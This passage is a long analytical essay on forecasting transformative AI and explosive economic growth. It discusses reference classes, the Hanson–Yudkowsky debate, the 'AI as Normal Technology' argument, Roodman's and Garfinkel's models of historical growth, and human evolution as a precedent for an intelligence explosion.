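So far a single observation has looked like weak evidence because the forecaster has had to consider many possible rates and sizes. It can be very strong evidence when there are only two theories and each gives the event a definite probability. If one theory gave the event a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.01, the likelihood ratio is 90. Someone who had given the first theory a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should now give it odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent.

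Gott describes two urns, one containing balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws ball number 7. The chance of drawing it was 1 in 10 for the first urn and 1 in 1,000 for the second, so a single ball makes the first urn 100 times as likely as the second. The example works because we know exactly what is in each urn.

The Industrial Revolution also gives a little evidence about how often such transitions happen. If they happen once every 10,000 years on average, the chance of exactly one since farming began is 37 per cent. If they happen once every million years, the chance is about 1 per cent, so the event favours the first rate by about 37 to 1. But it barely distinguishes the first rate from one transition every 5,000 years, which gives a chance of 27 per cent. The evidence is strong against extreme estimates but very weak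 for choosing between moderate ones, which are mostly what forecasters disagree about.

Most theories of economic growth don't assign the event a probability in advance, and one assigned afterwards is of little use. The calculation also goes wrong if nobody would have been there to observe the other outcome, which is one kind of selection effect. Even a correctly calculated ratio of 90 supports a theory only against the rival in the comparison. A third theory that also gave the event a probability of 0.9 would gain just as much support against that rival.

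### A hundred readings of one history

It may seem odd to speak of one observation when economists have figures for hundreds of separate years. But neighbouring years resemble each other so closely that most of the figures add very little. Autocorrelation measures this resemblance on a scale where 0 means that one reading is no guide to the next and 1 means that it is a perfect guide. Suppose we have *n* readings that vary around a fixed mean, that the correlation between neighbours is ρ, and that it fades by the same factor with each further step. The number of independent readings that would fix the mean equally well is roughly:

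n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

For 100 readings with an autocorrelation of 0.98, the effective sample size is 100 × 0.02/1.98, or about 1.01. This approximation is meant for longer series and is a little low here; an exact calculation gives about 1.8. By either calculation, the 100 readings are worth one or two independent ones.

Taking readings more often doesn't help. If we replaced 100 annual figures from this series with 1,200 monthly ones, the correlation between neighbouring figures would rise from 0.98 to about 0.998, and the formula would again give 1.01.

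More readings of one event, like the figures for England's 41 counties, can tell us about that event but can't replace observations of other events. Suppose that speed-ups vary from one transition to another with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, and that a single measurement of the Industrial Revolution has an error of 0.5. An estimate of the typical speed-up from that measurement has a standard error of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12. With a hundred independent measurements of the same revolution, the standard error falls to √(1² + 0.5²/100), or 1.00. Better records can't bring it below 1, but adding a second transition, measured with the same error as the first, would bring it down to 0.79.

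## Which class of events advanced AI belongs to

More measurements of the Industrial Revolution can't replace a second transition, so forecasters look for other kinds of events to compare with the arrival of advanced AI. It resembles many of them. AI is a technology, like electricity, but it may also turn out to be a new kind of agent, like the first humans. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right comparison the reference class problem.

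### John Smith in Madeira

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so the two classes lead to opposite predictions about whether living there would help him.

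Even if both figures are correct, we can't tell from them whether Madeira would help Smith. If English consumptives are less than a tenth of each group, Madeira might help all of them or harm all of them. We could count English consumptives separately, but Smith also has an age, an occupation and a family history, and each further detail leaves fewer people to count. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, which is a workable compromise for a doctor with thousands of records.

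Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem also affects theories that don't define probability as a frequency, including some that define it as a degree of belief. Many philosophers had treated it as a problem only for people who use the frequency definition. Hájek thought part of the problem would disappear if we accepted that every probability is conditional. On this view, Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and neither is his "real" chance. Hájek conceded that Smith still has to decide which chance to act on.

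### Six classes for one event

A forecaster of AI is in a worse position than Smith's doctor, because most of the classes that people have proposed are very small.

| Class | Members | What a forecaster would expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-mode transitions | Farming and industry, perhaps also the first human hunters and animal brains | A world economy that doubles within weeks |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam power, electricity, computers, the internet | Large effects that take decades to spread |
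| Cultural and social technologies | Writing, print, markets | New ways to use what other people know |
| Failed prophecies of a new world | Predictions of the apocalypse or of utopia | No new world |
| Arrival of a more capable species | Human beings | People lose control of their future |
| Changes in how design happens | The origin of life, the start of human design | A break so large that cautious forecasts look absurd |

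Some of these forecasts are compatible, since a technology could take decades to spread and then cause a jump in growth. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* mainly to stop people from thinking of large models as intelligent agents. Their position conflicts with the comparison to a new species but with little else in the table.

Failed prophecies are by far the most numerous, but they are beliefs, while the other classes consist of events. We can learn something from their record about people who expect a new world, but very little about machines. Whether a prophecy belongs to the class also depends partly on how it turned out. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and few people would now call that a failure. Even if we take the record at face value, a hundred failures and no successes would still give the next prophecy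 about a 1 per cent chance by Laplace's rule.

A technology can belong to two of these classes at once. According to an IMF article (2025), railways, steam-powered machinery and computers aroused hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI today. These technologies changed the economy, but the article cites their history as a reason to distrust extreme predictions.

### Reference class tennis

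When Hanson published his outside view of the Singularity in 2008, he warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception. One reader answered that for any reason to think AI is special among historical events, he could give a reason to think an AI-driven transition is special among transitions. Another said that using farming and industry to predict AI was like using gold and lead to predict the properties of neutron stars. He preferred a class of "genetic takeovers", in which one carrier of inherited information replaces another. Hanson replied that statisticians collect whatever data seem relevant, rather than choosing the right data first, and then see what they can ignore without changing the result much. That method works well with plenty of data, but there are few past transitions to collect.

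Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI at length later that year. Their dispute over method peaked in 2010, after a blogger known as taw argued that belief in the Singularity belongs in the same class as beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, he said, had ever come true. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, accused both taw and Hanson of using the outside view to end the argument. Hanson had written that people keep taking the inside view because it shows off their knowledge. Yudkowsky took this to mean that anyone who kept discussing how AI works was vain.

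Yudkowsky accepted the experiments in favour of the outside view. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who just guessed expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they remembered doing in the past. Predicting from past cases works here because there are many of them, and they resemble the next case as closely as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky compared it to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

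He then listed Hanson's evidence just as plainly, as four starting dates and doubling times, for animal brains, hunters, farmers and industry. He found the extrapolation interesting but didn't believe it. He also saw nothing in the behaviour of students to suggest that a forecaster should consider only these four facts.

He used the term "reference class tennis" for a dispute in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. If he had to choose a class, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, though he didn't trust that comparison much either. He expected that people would compare AI to the origin of life if one AI suddenly outgrew everything else, to farming if the whole economy sped up, and to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel if nothing happened. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that his predictions would be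 vague.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that the growth projection was only one of his many responses. He also saw forecasts as lying on a continuum rather than following two separate methods. Toward the outside end, people use surface features of widely known value, and toward the inside end, deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He judged these abstractions by how well grounded they were, and he thought Yudkowsky's were poorly grounded.

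Yudkowsky granted that Hanson didn't usually try to stop a discussion, but maintained that the 2008 post had done so. He asked whether Hanson simply won once he had declared his own abstractions closer to the surface. Yudkowsky suggested listing the past events without any labels and asking how much they implied about the future one. He thought farming, described this way, implied very little about self-improving AI. Hanson proposed comparing abstractions by their reliability, ambiguity and record of use, starting with Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky didn't object, but he still disliked the remark about showing off. Hanson explained that he had meant people rely too much on the inside view, not that they shouldn't explore it. Yudkowsky thought this was hardly better, since people could then discuss his arguments but not take them seriously.

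Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about aliens, where the choice of class is even more obviously open. Hanson thought the natural outside view of a meeting with aliens was the record of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky suggested instead extending a trend in which contacts become more peaceful as technology advances, which implies that aliens should be extremely peaceful. One could also note that nobody has seen aliens consume a star, and conclude that any nearby aliens are environmentalists. Yudkowsky suspected that people in such cases look for a class that supports what they already believe.

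Hanson's complaint was partly fair, since his 2008 post had asked readers to keep "a wary open mind". But Yudkowsky was right about the more important point, that success in forecasting when homework will be finished doesn't carry over to a class of four dissimilar events. One commenter cited Philip Tetlock's finding that simple statistical models generally beat political experts. This extends the case for the outside view beyond homework, but Tetlock had a great many forecasts to score. Yudkowsky's method has a similar weakness, because causal reasoning is most reliable when it uses concepts that have worked before, and nobody had yet used "recursive self-improvement" to predict anything.

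### Choosing a class with few members

Reichenbach's rule fails for AI because the narrowest class that fits, "machines that can do all the mental work people do", has no past members. Using a broader class requires deciding which differences to ignore.

One could choose the events whose causes most resemble those of AI. This is sensible if a theory already identifies the causes that matter, but a handful of cases can't supply that theory. Suppose there are four past events, two with a fast change and two with a slow one, and a forecaster considers 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the change began in one place or whether rivals could copy it. If the features have nothing to do with speed and are as random as coin tosses, each has a 1 in 8 chance of separating the fast events perfectly from the slow ones, counting a match in either direction. The chance that at least one of the 20 does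 so is:

1 − (7/8)²⁰ = 0.93

A forecaster would therefore probably find a "cause" where there was none. With 30 events, the chance would be about one in 27 million.

Statisticians have formal ways to decide whether to split a class. The Akaike information criterion adds a penalty for every quantity that a model has to estimate, so a finer classification is worth having only if it fits much better. For small samples, the penalty includes the term:

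2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *k* is the number of quantities. A single class needs two quantities, an average and a spread. Splitting the cases into two classes with different averages adds a third. With four cases and three quantities, the formula divides by zero, so the criterion can't show whether farming and industry belong in the same class as brains.

Another approach is to judge a class by its record of successful forecasts, and general-purpose technologies do best on this test. According to the economist Paul Krugman, studying electrification helped economists understand and predict the delayed payoff from computers. But he gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without any radical new technology, and to the boom that computers eventually produced, which ended disappointingly early. The comparison with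 electricity was therefore a poor guide to how long the gains would last.

A good record can also be misleading when the event is rare. Someone who predicted no transition at the start of every century since farming began would have been right about 99 times in 100, missing only the Industrial Revolution.

Records are more useful to someone who makes many predictions at once, as is common in machine learning. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small across many simultaneous predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer can be wrong about John Smith and still set the right premiums overall, but someone forecasting the Singularity is predicting a single event.

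A forecaster who can't choose one class of events might average the forecasts from several. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a jump in growth this century is 50 per cent based on growth transitions, 5 per cent based on general-purpose technologies, 1 per cent based on failed prophecies and 80 per cent based on the arrival of a new species. The average is 34 per cent. Adding a fifth class, changes in how design happens, also at 80 per cent, raises the average to 43 per cent. Adding cultural technologies instead, at 5 per cent, lowers it to 28 per cent. The average depends on which classes the forecaster includes, and people can add classes as they please.

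Averaging dates or growth rates is worse than averaging probabilities. The midpoint between doubling times of two weeks and 15 years is about seven and a half years, which neither class predicts. With probabilities, a forecaster can at least change the weights as evidence arrives, but this helps only if the classes predict different things about the next few years.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the most influential recent case for a particular class. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed thinking of AI as a "normal" technology, a term they applied even to electricity and the internet. They opposed the habit, common among both optimists and pessimists, of treating AI as something like a separate species.

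Their argument rests on the delay between an invention and its effects. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides this process into four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation by organisations. Factory electrification is the standard example of how long the last stage can take. Factory owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took decades.

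Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They denied that they were sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, but in practice they were choosing a reference class, and their expectation that AI will take decades to transform the economy depends on that choice.

To show that adoption is slow, they pointed to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after these models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI. Use of reasoning models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model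 automatically, which shows that some barriers to adoption are easy to remove.

People who expect AI to break with earlier technologies often cite a chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix did. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two months is long enough to measure curiosity but too short to see people reorganise their work. Threads, a social network, grew as fast and then disappointed. They concede that people used to get new technology gradually, as prices fell, whereas a company can now give a new AI capability to everyone at once. They think this change has made adoption only slightly faster and mostly explains why AI feels so sudden.

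Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster on the other side of the debate, who in 2021 described what AI would be like in 2026. They call his technical predictions eerily accurate but consider his predictions about society mostly wrong, as he has conceded. This fits their view that capabilities are easier to predict than effects, though it is one forecaster's record. Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent.

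Scott Alexander, another co-author of that scenario, was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* had so little on whether AI will improve itself, a question he considers central. He also argued that human ability is not a natural ceiling in tasks such as forecasting elections, because evolution did not select people for them. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, so people with better tools would improve too.

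Other critics object to the comparison itself. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, remarked that something on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal. He also doubted the opposite view, recalling that someone in Silicon Valley had told him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers within eighteen months. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, points out that before ChatGPT most people would have considered a transformation within decades quite fast. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens says she thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She may be right about its readers, but her objection has the same defect as the class of failed prophecies, because it concerns the believers and not AI.

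Much of this evidence does little to show which class AI belongs to. Slow adoption has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect it, and in Hanson's model a new growth mode also stays too small to notice until shortly before it takes over. Rapid progress in AI's abilities isn't decisive either, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if the abilities improve quickly. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

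Self-improvement would be a better test. In the main text of their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on its power, such as regulation and the pace at which organisations change, lie outside the system. In a footnote, they admitted they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement, though he still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

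If self-improvement would move AI from one class to another, we can't use AI's class to predict whether self-improvement will happen. We need direct evidence about AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on two case studies. Two cases are too few to show how far such agents are from doing research independently, and newer models may already do better.

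## Whether economic history shows one acceleration or several

Growth transitions are the best-documented precedents AI forecasters have, but people who study the record disagree about how many it contains. Some see a single break, with slow, irregular growth until the Industrial Revolution and fast growth afterward. Hanson sees a series of exponential growth modes with at least two jumps between them. Others think growth has sped up continuously as the world economy got bigger, so the farming and industrial revolutions are only bumps in a rising curve.

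In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) assembled estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The growth rates below are calculated from his estimates.

| Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.13% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
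| 1500–1700 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% |

The table gives some support to each reading. Growth jumps after 5000 BC and again after 1700, roughly when Hanson would date the starts of farming and industry. Over the whole table, though, the growth rate mostly rises as the economy gets bigger, which suggests continuous acceleration. If the figures from before 1500 are untrustworthy, the rest show only one clear acceleration.

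### Where the early figures come from

There are good reasons to distrust the population figures before 1500. Most of them come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In a passage quoted by Open Philanthropy, McEvedy and Jones admit that their early figures are hypothetical, adding that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Scholars do have some evidence, such as Chinese and Roman censuses.

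Other published totals rarely differ from theirs by more than 30 per cent, but this is weak confirmation because the scholars copied and adjusted each other's figures. The possible error is 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC, according to a database built for climate research.

Income per head is even less certain. Roodman relied on the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose only world figures before 1500 are for AD 1 and 1000. Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, for 10,000 BC, and filled most of the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per head falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 in his data, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. Income per head rose by about a fifth between AD 1 and 1000 according to DeLong's method, which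 supplied most of Hanson's data, but fell slightly according to Maddison.

The Stone Age figures are even worse. Roodman traces Hanson's only estimate from the middle of the hunting era, half a million people, to a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. But multiplying the area and population density in that paper gives 9.65 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed the paper contained an error. If so, the estimate no longer offers even weak support for steady growth in that era.

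### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee, proposed a mechanism that could have made growth speed up continuously. A larger population contains more people who might think of something useful. Any number of farmers can use the same plough design at once, so each improvement helps the whole population. Before industry, better technology mostly led to a larger population, which then produced more ideas.

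In its simplest form, the model starts with output equal to *AP*^α, where *A* is technology and *P* is population. The power α is below 1 because more people have to share the same land. Output per person is then *AP*^(α − 1). If births and deaths keep this at subsistence level, population has to grow at 1/(1 − α) times the rate at which technology improves. Suppose also that each person adds to technology at the same rate, so that technology improves at the rate *gP*. Then:

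growth rate of P = gP / (1 − α)

Twice as many people therefore grow twice as fast. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 1,000 years, the population would become infinite after 2,000. A more general version, which also works for output, is:

growth rate of y = s · y^B

This is Sandberg's simple growth model with *B* in place of φ − 1, so growth is exponential if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if *B* is positive. In the hyperbolic case, the time left until the model reaches infinity is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. Kremer's estimates of *B* ranged from about 1.0 to 1.2, based on population figures covering a million years.

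Population has not followed this curve. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar one and, apparently as a joke, predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Richer people began to have fewer children, which broke one link in Kremer's loop.

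The loop could still work through money. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of technology, labour, capital and skill, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, capital and skill, and technology makes each unit twice as productive. If the economy invests the same share of this larger output, it adds four units of each instead of one. It then has six of each and produces 36 units, so output grows fourfold in the first round and ninefold in the second.

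Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. Roodman argues that their prediction of steady growth comes from this assumption, and that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it doesn't explain why American income per head has grown by a fairly steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

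### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman added them by adapting an equation from the mathematics of finance:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Here *dY* is the change in output *Y* over a very short time *dt*. The term with *s* is growth from reinvestment, as before, and the term with δ allows for steady loss, such as decaying buildings or forgotten skills. The last term is a random shock whose typical size depends on σ and the size of the economy.

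A shock affects everything after it, because a larger economy grows faster. In 20 simulated histories that all start from the output of 10,000 BC, one explodes by 3000 BC, while others still have not by AD 5000. Kremer's regression did not carry shocks forward. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories with a known *B*, estimates from Kremer's method were scattered nearly three times as widely as those from the newer one.

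He had hoped that adding chance to the model would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. Instead, starting from output in 2019, his preferred version gives odds of about 1 in 10^69 that the economy never becomes infinite. The predicted date depends on which data he includes.

| Data used | Estimate of B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
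| From 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

Open Philanthropy gives a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side of 2047. This range and the tiny odds both assume that the equation is right. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and might either collapse or grow enormously, with AI the most likely cause of such growth. He doesn't expect output to become infinite. When he included natural resources that production uses up, the model produced a crash instead of an explosion.

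Roodman posted the paper again in May 2026, but the text still has its 2020 date and the data end in 2019, so there is no new estimate. There is some evidence that the projected date moves later as time passes. When he stopped the preferred series at 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047.

The projected date moves later because growth has been slower than the equation implies. At the 2019 level of output, Roodman's fitted values imply growth of about 7 per cent a year, but the actual rate was about 3 per cent. If we keep his *B* of 0.55 and start from 3 per cent, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 60 years, which moves the date to around 2080.

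To test whether the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past, Roodman fitted the equation only to data up to 1700 and simulated what might come next. According to Open Philanthropy, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of these simulations. He repeated this for later dates, each time using all the earlier data, and output was above the 90th percentile again in 1870 and 1913. If the equation were right, the chance of three such results in a row would be 1 in 1,000, though this exaggerates the evidence a little because the three were picked out after the results were known. Output was at a low percentile on all four dates tested since 1990.

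The Industrial Revolution was therefore more than a small departure from this curve. Roodman accepts that richer models explain both it and the recent slow growth better than his does. He also warns that he chose the form of the random term partly to make the equation solvable, and that this form may misstate the size of the shocks. At the 2019 level of output, his fitted values imply random variation of about 10 percentage points a year, far more than the world economy has had since 1950.

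### The case for a one-off transition

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published a critique of the case for continuous acceleration. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* cites it as part of an ongoing debate. Garfinkel thought the early data too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before modern times. When he used the population figures anyway, but only up to 1700, his confidence interval for *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This includes zero, so the figures are compatible with steady exponential growth throughout the farming era. That leaves only the acceleration of the last few centuries, which a one-off change could explain at least as well as a feedback loop that had been running for 10,000 years.

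This result is stronger evidence against Kremer's model than against Roodman's. It excludes a *B* of 1, but any *B* above zero eventually leads to infinity. Roodman estimated a *B* of 0.56 from population, with a standard error of 0.07, so his range overlaps with Garfinkel's.

Defenders of continuous acceleration also objected to a regression on growth between neighbouring dates and preferred to compare long periods. In the figures Roodman uses, population rose from 168 million in AD 1 to 438 million in 1500. At that pace, it would have grown nearly 600-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, but it grew only 42-fold. It's hard to believe the estimate for 10,000 BC is wrong by enough to close this gap.

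However, whether the farming era shows acceleration depends heavily on the doubtful estimate for AD 1. Suppose the true figure was 252 million, which is 50 per cent above the estimate and well within the 75 per cent margin of error. Growth after AD 1 would then have been slower than the estimate implies, and at that pace the population would have grown 40-fold over the previous 10,000 years. It would actually have grown 63-fold, so growth would have slowed after AD 1.

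The figures after 1500 are better, but potatoes and maize from the Americas complicate them, because these crops helped populations grow in Europe and Asia. If the crops' arrival was a lucky accident, some of the speed-up before industry came from them rather than from a growing stock of ideas, though one could argue that the better ships that brought them were among those ideas.

Garfinkel gave weight to what historians know about how people lived. Unlike wandering foragers, settled farmers could build up herds and stores of food. Industrial economies had fossil fuels, organised research and modern banks, which farming societies lacked. He found it plausible that these differences allowed faster growth. His critics replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden break harder to explain, because changes that happen at different times add up to a smooth acceleration. Garfinkel answered that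 the changes may have set each other off, and that we can observe that they happened within a few centuries even if we don't know why. He's right that an unexplained break can still be real, but a forecaster who can't explain the last one has little idea what would cause another.

Part of the disagreement is about how to compare a simple model with a complicated one. Hanson's curves have eight adjustable values and Roodman's equation has four, so Hanson's should fit better even if there were never any separate growth modes. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, corrects for this by subtracting half the natural logarithm of the number of observations from a model's log-likelihood for each adjustable value. With the 35 observations in Roodman's preferred series, the penalty for four extra values is 2 × ln 35, or 7.1. Hanson's model would therefore score better only if it made the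 data more than about 1,200 times as probable as Roodman's does.

We can't apply the rule to the published results because Hanson measured how far the data lie from a smooth curve, whereas Roodman calculated how probable each figure is given the one before. Roodman argues that only a model with a full account of its errors can show where it fails, as his does for the nineteenth century. A fairer test would have each model forecast one century at a time, using only earlier data, and compare the probabilities the models gave the actual outcomes. This test would still rely mostly on the figures that Garfinkel distrusts.

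Garfinkel also doubted Hanson's neat exponentials. He thought growth before industrialization was more likely irregular, with some upper limit. His critics pointed out that if past revolutions followed little pattern, there is less reason to rule out another one soon. Garfinkel largely accepted this and thought people may simply know very little about the subject.

### Productivity that grows by equal steps

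The modern record is much better, and some of it doesn't even show exponential growth. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage. Jones and his co-authors compared this with additive growth, in which it rises by the same amount each year:

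exponential: next year's productivity = this year's × (1 + g)

additive: next year's productivity = this year's + b

If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That increase was 2.5 per cent at first, but only 1.25 per cent 40 years later, when productivity had doubled. The additive model, which assumes that productivity grows by a constant amount each year, was fitted to data up to 1983 and forecast the next 36 years well. The exponential model, which assumes a constant percentage, predicted far too much growth. What economists have called a productivity slowdown may therefore just be constant yearly increases measured as percentages.

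For a longer test, Jones and colleagues used American data from 1890 to 2022. They initially gave the exponential model a 90 per cent probability, then shifted probability to whichever model made better ten-year forecasts, with an adjustment to keep a few good years from counting too much. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, but by 2022 the additive model had almost all the probability. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries they studied, and in Taiwan and Korea during their years of rapid growth. The result for China was ambiguous.

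In the notation used for Kremer's model, additive growth means that *B* is −1, so the growth rate falls as the level rises. This doesn't directly contradict Roodman's estimate of 0.55, because world output also depends on population, investment and poor countries catching up, and Roodman's data cover 12,000 years instead of 130. Jones and colleagues didn't test a hyperbolic model, and they accept that they couldn't reject some models that curve upward less than an exponential. But their result counts against the idea that the leading economies have been speeding up as a feedback loop through technology would suggest.

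But the size of the step has changed. With American productivity in 1890 set to 1, the step was about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. Neither model could have predicted this. If productivity normally grows by equal steps and occasionally moves to larger ones, all lasting acceleration comes from these breaks. That is closer to Hanson's picture than to Kremer's, though the breaks are smaller and more frequent than Hanson's.

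### What each reading implies for the next acceleration

| Reading | Past cases | What it suggests about another acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| A single break | One | It could happen, but one case gives almost no guide to how soon or how large |
| Exponential modes | Two, or three with the growth of animal brains | A sudden jump to a much shorter doubling time, with little warning |
| Continuous acceleration | No separate cases, only one long process | Growth should already be rising, and should keep rising until something stops it |

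The third reading uses every figure in the series, but those figures all come from one history and can be used to predict the future only if the same process continues. Growth does not appear to have kept rising since the 1970s, which is therefore a serious problem for this reading. It is not a problem for Hanson's reading, because he expects steady growth within a mode.

Roodman points out that a series of ever-faster growth modes would eventually end in a singularity, just as a single smooth acceleration would. Suppose each mode lasts eight doublings and is 100 times as fast as the one before. If the first doubling time is 15 years, the first mode lasts 120 years, the second lasts 1.2 years, and all the later ones together take less than a week. Nobody thinks an economy could really do this, but the example shows that rejecting the smooth curve doesn't remove the prediction of explosive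 growth.

Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that separate modes would weaken his case for explosive growth this century but not overturn it. Most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth if machines take over both research and production, and that argument doesn't depend on what happened in 5000 BC. He also thinks either reading counters the claim that growth has always been constant. A single break would counter it too, but wouldn't support any particular date. Karnofsky suspects that history may mix periods of continuous acceleration with periods that look more like separate modes.

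Better evidence would help most for the years between AD 1 and 1500, where a moderate error changes the answer. Archaeologists can estimate changes in population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and Garfinkel collected regional studies in which growth surged when intensive farming began. If growth sped up suddenly and independently in several regions, forecasters would have more than one farming transition to study. But the number of remains also depends on how people lived and what they left behind, and Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that these studies don't help in choosing between one acceleration and several. Roodman considered fitting his equation to separate continents, but found the series for the Americas before European contact too short and uncertain.

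Waiting will also provide new data. In Roodman's preferred version, output in 2029 is most likely to be about 2.2 times its 2019 level, while steady growth of 3 per cent a year would make it 1.34 times. But the shocks in his equation are so large that growth that slow would still have about a one-in-ten chance, according to a rough calculation from his fitted values. Over 20 years, the chance of growth that slow would be about one in thirty.

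A sudden rise in growth could be the start of a new mode or a return to the hyperbolic curve. The next few doublings would help show which. On the hyperbolic curve, with a *B* of 0.55, each doubling should take about a third less time than the one before, whereas in a new mode the doubling time should stabilize.

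## What human evolution shows about an intelligence explosion

Human brains have changed little since farming began, so the record of economic growth can't show what happens when minds improve. The only precedent for that is the evolution of the human brain, after which humans came to dominate the planet. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this precedent in their 2008 debate, and people who expect AI to improve very suddenly still rely on it.

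### Small changes and large gains

Humans and chimpanzees share most of their genes, and their ancestors separated only a few million years ago. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that our ancestors got so far ahead because one improvement led to another. An ability to understand other apes may have led to self-understanding and then to language. Language made politics possible, and politics rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. Natural selection could then have worked at a steady pace and still produced something that looks like a jump. He admitted to arguing from "a sample size of one", and from a process very different from human thought.

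Yudkowsky argued in his 2013 paper that if intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, the later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. Instead, *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years to evolve from the small-brained *Australopithecus*, and *Homo sapiens* appeared about 1.8 million years after that. But nobody has a scale for measuring how much intelligence improved in each interval, so Yudkowsky could only point to brain sizes, tools and campfires, which seemed to him to show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

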